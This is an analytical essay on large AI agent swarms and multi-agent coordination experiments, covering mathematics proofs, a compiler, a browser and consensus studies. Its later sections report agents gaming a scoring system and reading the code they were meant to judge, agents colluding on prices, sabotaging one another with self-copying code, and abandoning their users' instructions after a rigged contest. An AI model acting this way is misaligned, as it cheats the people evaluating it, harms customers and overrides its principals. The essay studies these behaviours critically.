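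### Whether training overturns the earlier limits

Training clearly removed one obstacle, the agents' failure to pool what they knew. Before training, agents in the numbers task almost never managed this, and adding independent agents could not have helped. The result comes from two simple tasks and one training run per method, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

It is a weaker test of the 45% rule, because the solo-trained agents in the maze succeeded less than 45% of the time, and the rule predicts that adding agents helps in that case. Kimi K2.5 is stronger evidence against the rule, because it scored 60.6 on BrowseComp as a single agent and still improved as a swarm. But the swarm probably had a larger budget, and its advantage was small once the single agent managed its context well.

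The *s³* experiment also doesn't compare the team with a single agent that has the whole team's tokens, which was the hardest comparison for groups in the Google and MIT study. Each maze agent had 8,192 tokens, or about ten for each move of a full search. A single agent with the tokens of all four would have 42 per move, and might find the exit about as often as the team if its context window were large enough. It would take longer, so the team could still be better when time is short.

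*Avalon-M1*, which trained a chief executive agent to hire and direct specialists, came closer to making that comparison. Jha and colleagues report that a single agent that spent the same number of tokens on longer reasoning achieved about three fifths of the organisation's gain. However, *Avalon-M1* did not train a single agent on the same tasks, so some of the remaining two fifths may come from training rather than from working together.

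## Large swarms at work on mathematics and software

Most controlled tests of swarms have used small teams on tasks invented for the test, while the largest swarms have worked on real problems, usually without a control group. Their successes prove that a swarm can solve such problems, but rarely show whether the swarm or the model was responsible, or whether people would have been slower.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

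The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began its attempt on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It used an internal model that was much stronger than GPT-6 Astra and still in training. Groups of agents worked on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.

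The official problem has four versions. Proving version A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so that at least some agents would be working towards the right answer.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity even when no outside force acts on it. The result surprised OpenAI, which then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

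The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. By Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, it had proved version C, and the result also settled D. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and the proof passed. Quanta Magazine quotes an OpenAI estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

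### How often the agents exchanged messages

While solving the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Each of the 10,000 agents sent an average of 270 messages, or about three an hour. The 27 people in the first Polymath project wrote about 30 comments each in 37 days. Between messages, the agents wrote an average of about 48,000 tokens, roughly half a novel.

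This suggests that agents mostly worked alone, for about 20 minutes at a time. If a typical message was 500 tokens long, messages made up only 1% of what the agents wrote. Most agents probably never contacted most of the others. A group of 10,000 has almost 100 million possible sender-receiver pairs, so if each message went to one agent, at least 97% of those pairs never exchanged anything.

The hourly average is rough because many agents joined late. If the Euler agents started on the first day, about 38 hours remained when they got their result. An agent that joined then and sent 270 messages would have averaged about seven an hour. The average of 48,000 tokens per message is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the number of agents or how long each one worked.

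Even an accurate average may not show how a group is organised. Suppose 100 of the agents acted as coordinators and sent half the messages. Each would have sent 13,500, or about 150 an hour, while the other 9,900 agents sent one or two an hour. The average would be the same if all 10,000 were equals who occasionally exchanged messages. It also doesn't show how many agents read each message or how useful the message was. A single warning that a step is false could save thousands of agents from building on it.

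On the other problems combined, the agents sent 2.2 million messages and wrote 170 billion tokens, or about 77,000 tokens per message. The Navier–Stokes agents therefore sent about 60% more messages per token written. Communication may have helped them succeed, but agents that are making progress also have more to report.

### What people contributed

People at OpenAI made several decisions that shaped the result:

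- They chose the problems and decided which groups would work on which version.
- They moved agents to Navier–Stokes once the Euler solution made it look promising.
- They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.
- They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts.

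Agents could message only their own group, so people carried ideas between groups with Codex's help. This matters for judging the swarm because the group that found the proof had received such guidance.

The agents also built on years of human work, so the 88 hours cover only the last stage of a much longer effort. Quanta Magazine traces the strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into one that has a singularity. By 2023 they had used this strategy to prove that a version of the Euler equations can break down. But their solution needed an outside force that was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

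The closest thing to a human comparison is the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who proved with help from several AI models that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Their progress was slow for most of a year, and they had a computer-checked proof by 22 August. OpenAI's agents needed about 50 hours for the version without a force. OpenAI had a stronger model, and the rumours gave it reason to think such problems were within reach, which may explain part of the large difference in speed.

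The two efforts may not have been fully independent, either. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of the pair's approach and whether their private work in Codex had played a role. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, though OpenAI says its Euler proof was completely different.

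### Whether the proof needed 10,000 agents

No agent attempted the Navier–Stokes problem alone, but the Euler result suggests that a much smaller group can do a great deal. The Euler result took 100 agents about 5,000 agent-hours in total, while 10,000 agents working for the full 88 hours would have used 880,000, or 176 times as many. Scientific American reports that the prompt for another OpenAI proof included an instruction to delegate work to as many as 64 agents.

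In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude solved an even more famous problem by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding Claude from a simplified problem towards the real one, until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November.

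Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the Lean proof is 17 million lines long. At ten tokens a line, one agent writing 80 tokens a second would need about 25 days to write it. Several agents probably shared that job, but Alpöge describes the discovery itself as a collaboration between one person and Claude. This makes it more likely that the models, rather than the size of the swarm, explain most of the recent breakthroughs in mathematics. The swarm may still have made the Navier–Stokes proof much faster, since 100 agents writing at the same speed would have taken about a year to produce the 130 billion tokens that 10,000 agents wrote.

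### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code, in this case written in the programming language C, into instructions that a processor can run. The agents had no orchestrator. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the second had to choose another. When an agent finished, the software around it started a new session with an empty context window.

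Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. They produced 140 million tokens, or 1,400 per line of the finished program, so most of their output went into reasoning, testing and code they later replaced. The compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites and could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

The first tests were easy to share because each agent could fix a different failure. Linux was harder because every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' repairs, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and leaving the rest to the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault was probably in the files left to the agents' compiler, so different agents could look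 for different faults. This reduced the sequential share of the work, which limits the speedup from adding agents under Amdahl's law.

The compiler also has serious limits. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end of development, new features often broke old ones. The compiler still impressed Chris Lattner, an expert in the field, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*.

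Carlini set the same project for earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 produced one that could. This suggests the model mattered a great deal, though a single agent running Opus 4.6 might also have produced one, given enough time. No human team built a compiler for comparison. Carlini says $20,000 is a fraction of what writing one himself would have cost, which is plausible but only an estimate.

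### Thousands of agents write a browser

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, used far more agents to build a web browser from scratch. Its engineer Wilson Lin wanted to know whether ten times as much computing would produce ten times as much useful work.

The first designs failed, as Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A single agent lost track of what it was doing and kept announcing that it had finished. Lin then tried agents with equal roles, which used a shared file to record who was doing what. An agent had to lock this file before changing it, and agents often kept the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three. Lin also tried a version without locks, but the agents still avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes.

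Carlini's agents used locks successfully, probably because each lock covered a single task and an agent could always choose another task. Lin's 20 agents all had to wait for the same file, and together did the work of two. By Amdahl's law, this means the waiting had made about 47% of the work sequential.

In the design that worked, planners divided the project into parts and could assign parts to planners below them. Workers carried out single tasks and never communicated with each other. Each worker sent one report, including any concerns or discoveries, to the planner that had requested its task. Planners could use these reports when they set new tasks, so the group was still a swarm, but it depended on keeping most communication away from the workers.

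Lin also had to allow small errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards. When he required every change to be error-free, one small fault could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Once he allowed small errors, work continued and the error rate stayed low and steady, though the code would need a final clean-up before release.

Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that the swarm had about 2,000 agents at its peak. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 saved changes an hour. That is far above the average, since the whole project had nearly 30,000 saved changes, or fewer than 180 an hour even if all of them came from the swarm's main week of work. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code that week.

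The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly. JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, didn't work because the agents had switched it off while still building that part. They had also used outside software for jobs, such as page layout, that Lin thinks they should perhaps have done themselves. He blames his instructions, which didn't say what outside software they could use. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works". Another Cursor engineer said he wouldn't replace Chrome with it.

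Cursor never meant the browser for everyday use, but it succeeded as an experiment in coordination. Hundreds of agents worked on one program for a week without anyone intervening, and the code remained coherent. Lin's evidence that the system scales well is that the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of agents. This measures how much the agents wrote, not how much the browser improved as agents were added. He thought a single agent would be far too slow to build a complete browser, which is a good reason to use a swarm, but he didn't measure the difference. There was also no human team building the same half-working browser for comparison. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* says only that such projects typically take human teams months.

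### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, directly compares nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents with people on a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. If AI becomes more capable than people, they will have to supervise systems that are better than they are. To imitate this, the researchers used a weak model to train a stronger one. They wanted the strong model to do as well as it would if it had trained on correct answers.

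They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

score = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct answers, a method that got the strong model to 70% would score 0.5.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents shared their findings on a forum and their code in a common store.

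The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, whereas the agents worked for 800. The agents also started with the code for the existing methods and could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. They were free to invent new methods, while the people had only tuned known ones, and nine researchers with the same freedom might have scored far above 0.23. Even so, the agents took less elapsed time, and closing nearly the whole gap is remarkable.

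The study also shows how much a swarm can depend on what people tell it at the start. The successful agents each began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. When nine agents started without one, they soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost three times as much as the people, which would be a little under 0.69. The assigned directions therefore added roughly 0.3 to the score. A developer could just as easily give different directions to agents that work independently.

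Wen and colleagues didn't test nine agents without the forum, so it's unclear how much communication helped. In their early trials, though, agents did better when each had a copy of everyone's findings to browse than when they had to search a database. This hints that the findings were useful, since otherwise the way agents reached them would hardly have mattered.

Having a clear score to aim for helped the agents succeed, but it also encouraged them to cheat. Some found the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. In a programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and read the results. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

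The researchers applied the agents' best method to mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and to programming, where it scored 0.47, about double the score of the best human-tuned method. But when they tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic suspects its test was too simple, but also found that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

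## Reaching agreement and acting at the same time

Suppose ten agents all decide to repair the same file. They may have agreed on it by exchanging messages, or each may have picked it separately (correlated behaviour). Either way, the fault may be in another file. If the agents still pick the same file when their messages are blocked, they did not need the messages. Testing whether they agree on the right file requires a task with a known answer, but the most widely reported experiment on agreement among agents used a task with no right answer.

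### A thousand agents and two letters

The experiment with a thousand agents that Öz reported in August 2026 comes from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), since published in *Science Advances*. At the start, half the agents supported the letter k and half supported z. The software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of every other agent's current choice and asked which letter it would support. It repeated this until all the agents agreed or time ran out. In a typical run, each agent had about ten turns.

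The agents had no memory of earlier turns and no instructions to agree. The researchers swapped the two letters at random between turns so that a model's slight bias toward one letter could not decide the result. They could not have used "yes" and "no", because the models had a strong bias toward "yes".

The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all released by mid-2024. In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. Poor counting alone does not explain the weaker models' failure, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was right more often than GPT-4 Turbo when asked which letter appeared more often in a nearly balanced list.

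### How a small majority grows

The margin m is the number of agents that support the first option, minus the number that support the second, divided by the size of the group. If 60 agents out of 100 support the first option, m is 0.2. If all of them do, m is 1. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for nearly every model, the probability that an agent chooses the first option on its turn is close to

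P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent tends to follow the majority. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and if β is very large, it almost always joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with their neighbors.

Suppose the margin m is 0.2, so 60% of the group supports the leading option, and β is 1.5. Then tanh(0.3) is 0.291, so an agent chooses the leading option with a probability of 64.6%. That is more than 60%, so the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.8 instead, tanh(0.16) is 0.159 and the probability is 57.9%, so the lead tends to shrink. In general, the margin changes at a rate of tanh(βm) − m, which is 0.091 in the first case and −0.041 in the second. When the margin is small, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so a small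 lead grows if β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

A growing lead may still not reach full agreement. When β is 1.5, the margin settles at about 0.86, with 93 agents out of 100 agreeing. The other seven remain because an agent sometimes picks the minority option even when everyone else agrees. The chance of this is roughly e^(−2β), or 5% when β is 1.5. A group of N agents will therefore have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters on average, and it is likely to reach full agreement only if that number is below one, which requires β to be above ½ ln N. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold with a more careful argument. The threshold is 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

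Larger groups therefore need a stronger pull towards the majority, but for most models this pull, β, weakens as the group grows. The critical group size is the size at which β falls below the threshold. Beyond it, the time needed to agree grows exponentially. The critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Evidence for the largest groups is limited, since the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run.

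### The comparison with Dunbar's number

De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, which they put at about 200 for people. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from the University of Konstanz, concludes that current models are much better than people at agreeing on a solution.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because no people took part in it. Dunbar's number is a limit on relationships, and people don't need relationships with each other to make the same choice. Concert audiences of several thousand can clap in time, for example. The agents also had a complete, current list of what everyone else had chosen, which informal human groups rarely have. A thousand people watching a live count of votes might agree quickly too.

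The study measured time in turns, so it doesn't show that agents agree in less clock time than people, though they probably would because models read much faster. De Marzo is more careful than the press release. In Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, he calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

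### Agreement between pairs

Agents can also agree without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

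With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds, although each round contains more games in a larger group. Agents mostly kept their letter after a match and changed it after a mismatch (99.4% and 97.3% of the time, respectively, in one test with two letters). People in earlier laboratory experiments also developed shared names this way, so the naming game shows that agents can do it too, but not that they do it better.

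When agents running Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M, a new agent picked each about half the time, but groups favoured M. This suggests that chance alone does not decide which letter wins. The preference appeared only once agents had a history, so testing new agents one at a time would not have revealed it. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time.

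The bias matters more in larger groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. For one pair of words, GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and 100% in groups of 1,000. A few early chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but they tend to cancel out in a large one.

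Some groups settled on a word that their members had not preferred at first. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". The choice also depended on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", groups running two of the models chose "her" and groups running the other two chose "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

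### How a minority changes a group's choice

Once a group of agents had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the whole group's choice. Among agents, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of agents can therefore be much easier or much harder to sway than groups of people, and a developer would have to test each model to find out which.

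De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied choices on which models do have opinions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions and added a bias h to the earlier formula:

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

A positive h means that the agents lean towards the first position. If β is 2 and h is 0.1, a group that starts evenly divided moves towards the first position. But if 90% of the agents start out supporting the other position, m is −0.8 and tanh(2 × −0.7) is −0.89, so the majority grows. The group gets stuck on a position it would not have chosen from an even start. With a stronger bias of h = 0.5, tanh(2 × −0.3) is −0.54 and the group begins to move back towards the first position.

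Both cases occurred with the model Gemma 3 27B. Groups that began evenly divided between classifying people by gender identity and by biological sex settled on gender identity. When 90% of members started with biological sex, nearly all the groups stayed with it. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up preferring renewables. Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs.

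A temporary minority could also cause a lasting change. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 that had settled on gender identity. The group switched to biological sex and stayed there after the stubborn agents had left. The paper says such attacks need only small numbers of agents, but 35 is a lot to add to a group of 50. The risk is still real, because an attacker could create 35 agents much more cheaply than it could recruit 35 people.

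### Converging too early

Agreement is harmful if it ends a search before anyone has found a good answer. In *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, Zomer and De Domenico (2026) had swarms of agents look for the best value of a mathematical function. They compared the agents with particle swarm optimisation, an older method in which simple points, called particles, follow fixed rules that draw them towards the best places found so far. A single agent made better decisions than a single particle, but the agents' tendency to agree made the swarm prone to settling too early. Giving agents fewer connections reduced the problem, though the swarm then usually took longer to converge than the particles did.

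Agents can cause the same problem before they exchange any messages. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), 16 copies of one model searched a large grid for the square with the highest payoff, and each could see three neighbours' results. The copies tended to start in the centre, so the first round taught them little more than one agent would have learned. Adding a sentence that told each agent to choose its first square at random increased the group's payoff by more than three times the difference between the best and worst of eight communication networks.

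In an earlier experiment with a similar game, people did better in networks where a discovery needed fewer steps to reach everyone. The agents showed this pattern only when they started at random. Fast communication seems to help a group only if its members have different things to report.

Agents may need several rounds of discussion to find the right answer to a problem. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), agents took about two rounds to agree on an answer to easier problems and four for hard competition mathematics. They often changed their answers after reading each other's reasoning, so a majority in one round could disappear in the next. A fixed limit on rounds would therefore either stop some discussions too early or waste tokens on easy problems.

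Agents can also abandon a right answer to agree with others. Dolan describes a version of Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments, in which people often gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else had. Models that always answered correctly on their own began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had done so. They conformed more when the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than when it consisted of "kids" or "chatbots".

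### Groups that split as they grow

Larger groups can fail in the opposite way, by never agreeing. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and asked the group to name the country. The agents talked in pairs and could remember the last eight messages they received. The groups had between 4 and 128 agents, according to Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an article for NTT Research, where Tanaka leads a laboratory. Accuracy was highest with 16 agents and declined in larger groups.

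A group counted as agreeing if at least 85% of its members named the same country, and as polarised if it did not agree and at least two countries each had 25% or more. As groups grew, they agreed on the wrong country less often but became polarised more often. In one game with France's flag, a group of four agents had too little evidence to identify it, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Peru's flag also has red and white vertical stripes, so an agent that sees only those colours can't tell the two apart. Adding agents brings in more who have seen blue, but also more who can reasonably believe the flag is Peru's and persuade each other.

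The agents' short memory may be part of the reason. In a group of 16, the eight messages an agent remembers could come from more than half of the other agents, but in a group of 128 they could come from at most 6%. A large group could therefore contain two camps whose members rarely hear enough from the other side. If so, the best size would depend on how the agents communicate, and 16 would have no special significance.

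Polarisation can be better than agreement on a wrong answer. If the right answer is France, a group split between France and Peru still includes it, and a person or another agent can check both. If the whole group agrees on Peru, there is no sign that anything is wrong.

Better instructions and a mixture of models both helped. In groups of eight where everyone saw everyone's guesses, advice on how to weigh other agents' reports raised the average share of correct agents from 54% to 81%. When agents talked only in pairs, encouraging them too strongly to rely on others made them less accurate. The most accurate groups of eight combined GPT-4o, which stayed closer to what it saw, with GPT-5.4, whose wrong guesses more often conflicted with its piece of the flag. Mixing models mostly didn't help in Kim and colleagues' tests, so it probably works only when the models make different mistakes and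 are about equally good.

### When every agent makes the same choice

The 18 agents out of 30 that gave their code the same name caused little harm, but Anthropic found that the same uniformity can be harmful when agents share a limited resource. In one experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system that could handle only a few at a time, and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

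Each agent had a sensible reason to ask more often, since that improved its chances if the others did not. People behave similarly when they keep refreshing a page to buy concert tickets, but they give up at different times, while copies of one model are likely to choose the same strategy. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules. Random delays could also help, for the same reason that random starting squares helped in the grid search.

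The copies did no better in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could talk to each other and one might have expected identical agents to realize that they would all make the same choice.

In another experiment, uniformity helped the agents but would have hurt their customers. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut each other until little profit remains, because if everyone charges $15 for something that costs $10, a seller who charges $14.99 can take all the customers. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices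 by the third round.

When Anthropic removed the private channel and all other direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of prices. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Competing sellers also end up with equal prices, so equal prices are evidence of collusion only if they stay well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how high they were. The agents could also still communicate through the list, by using their prices to signal what they wanted the others to charge. Still, the experiment shows that blocking messages may not stop agents from coordinating when they can see what the others do.

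### Copies with incompatible instructions

Copies of a model do not share interests when their instructions conflict. Anthropic tested what happens in that case by having three copies of the same model work on one program and telling each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model it tested, for up to four hours per run.

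Copies of every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, sometimes with software that copied itself. Anthropic distinguishes three ways the conflict could end: one agent locked the others out (force), all but one gave up (passivity), or all three agreed on a solution (truce).

| Model | How the conflicts ended |
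|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of runs unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | truce in 98% of runs |

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic counts such a run as a truce if the agent later reversed what it had done. The more capable models could also use force sooner. Still, in many of these runs the agents realized that the others only had different instructions, so they removed their own harmful code and asked a person to decide.

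Agents sometimes agree to a truce that their users would not want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program fastest. The agent working in Rust planned to propose measures that looked neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their own users had asked for.

Anthropic did not give three engineers the same conflicting instructions. Engineers can sabotage each other too, but most would probably first ask a colleague or manager what was going on. So the experiment suggests that older models handle this kind of conflict worse than people do, though the newest models may be closer to people.

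### A direct comparison with people

Most of these experiments reward agents for doing the same thing or measure whether they do. Many jobs require members of a group to do different things at the same time. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) directly compares LLMs with people on such a task. Each member of a group chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. Players could not communicate or see each other's choices. After each round, they all learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games also by how much. They had 15 rounds to hit the target exactly.

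Reaching a target total is difficult for players who all think alike. Suppose ten players learn that their total is 10 too low. If each of them adds 10, the total becomes 90 too high. If each then subtracts 90, it becomes 810 too low. To correct the original error, either one player must add 10 while the others keep their numbers, or all ten must add 1.

Maini and colleagues compared models with people who had played the same games in an earlier study. The table gives the average number of rounds to a solution, counting unsolved games as 15. Both models reasoned step by step before choosing.

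| Players and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3, exact error | 4.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 2–3, too high or too low | 9.3 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 4–7, exact error | 8.7 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| 4–7, too high or too low | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 10–17, exact error | 11.1 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| 10–17, too high or too low | 12.9 | 12.6 | 14.1 |

The better model did about as well as people, and clearly better in small groups that learned only the direction of the error. People gained much more than the agents did from learning the exact size of the error. When the total was 100 too low, human groups added about 77 on average, while groups of agents added about 139 and overshot. People also got faster from one game to the next, but the agents mostly did not.

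People and models differed most in who changed their number. In games with exact feedback, 19% of players in groups of 10 to 17 people kept the same number throughout, which left fewer people to adjust the total. They had divided the work this way without discussing it. None of the models kept the same number throughout in these games.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Some of the difference also seems easy to remove, since Maini and colleagues successfully trained another model to keep its number more often. Agents also play a round much faster than people, so a group of agents that takes as many rounds as a human group will usually finish sooner.

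Agents are therefore more uniform than people, which helps when any shared choice will do, such as a common name or file format. The experiments don't show that agents are better than people at acting together in general. Uniformity hinders them when they need to search different places, take turns or make different corrections, unless someone gives them different roles or tells them to choose at random.

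## How information passes from agent to agent

If one agent in a large swarm finds that a test program all the agents use is faulty, how much the news helps depends on how many other agents it reaches, how soon, how accurately, and whether they use it. A swarm can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a warning may reach every agent within a minute but have no effect because each agent has thousands of other messages to read. A false warning can also spread as fast as a true one.

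### How fast a message can spread

Mathematicians often model a spreading message in rounds. In each round, every agent that knows the message picks another agent at random and tells it. *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* (Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser, 2020) studies the case where any agent can contact any other. The message then takes about log₂ N + ln N rounds to reach all N agents. For 1,200 agents, that is 10.2 + 7.1, or about 17 rounds.

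The term log₂ N covers the beginning, when almost every message reaches an agent that doesn't have the information yet, so the number of informed agents doubles each round. The term ln N covers the end, when most messages go to agents that already have it. If nearly all 1,200 agents each tell one random agent, the chance that none of them picks a particular agent is (1 − 1/1,200)^1,200, or about 37%. Each round therefore leaves about 37% of the uninformed agents without the information, and it takes seven rounds to get from 1,200 to about one.

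Information reaches the last agents faster if they ask for it instead of waiting to be told. When 10% of the group doesn't have the information, only about 10% of those agents happen to ask another agent that doesn't have it, which leaves 1% of the group. The next round leaves 0.01%. For a group of N agents, *Asymptotics for Pull on the Complete Graph* (2021) gives the total time as log₂ N + log₂ ln N rounds, plus a small constant.

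No method can beat log₂ N rounds, because the number of agents that know can at most double each time.

| Agents | Rounds, telling at random | Rounds, asking at random | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 16 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 34 | 24 | 20 |

Random telling also wastes messages. Reaching 1,200 agents this way takes more than 9,000 messages, although 1,199 would be enough if no agent received the news twice. *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010) describes a method that comes close to the minimum for both rounds and messages.

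The formulas also apply to people, so in this model agents can spread news faster only because their rounds are shorter. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem each sent a message about every 20 minutes. If they passed on news at that rate to agents chosen at random, it would reach all of them in a little over seven hours. The same process would take about three weeks among 10,000 people who each told one person a day.

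With a shared store, agents don't have to pass a message along in rounds. One agent posts the message and the others read it. If every agent checks the store at least once an hour, they all see the message within an hour, whether there are 1,200 of them or a million. They also all read the original, whereas errors can build up when agents pass a message along. The drawback is that every agent has to read, or at least search, what all the others have posted.

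### OpenAI's accidental message board

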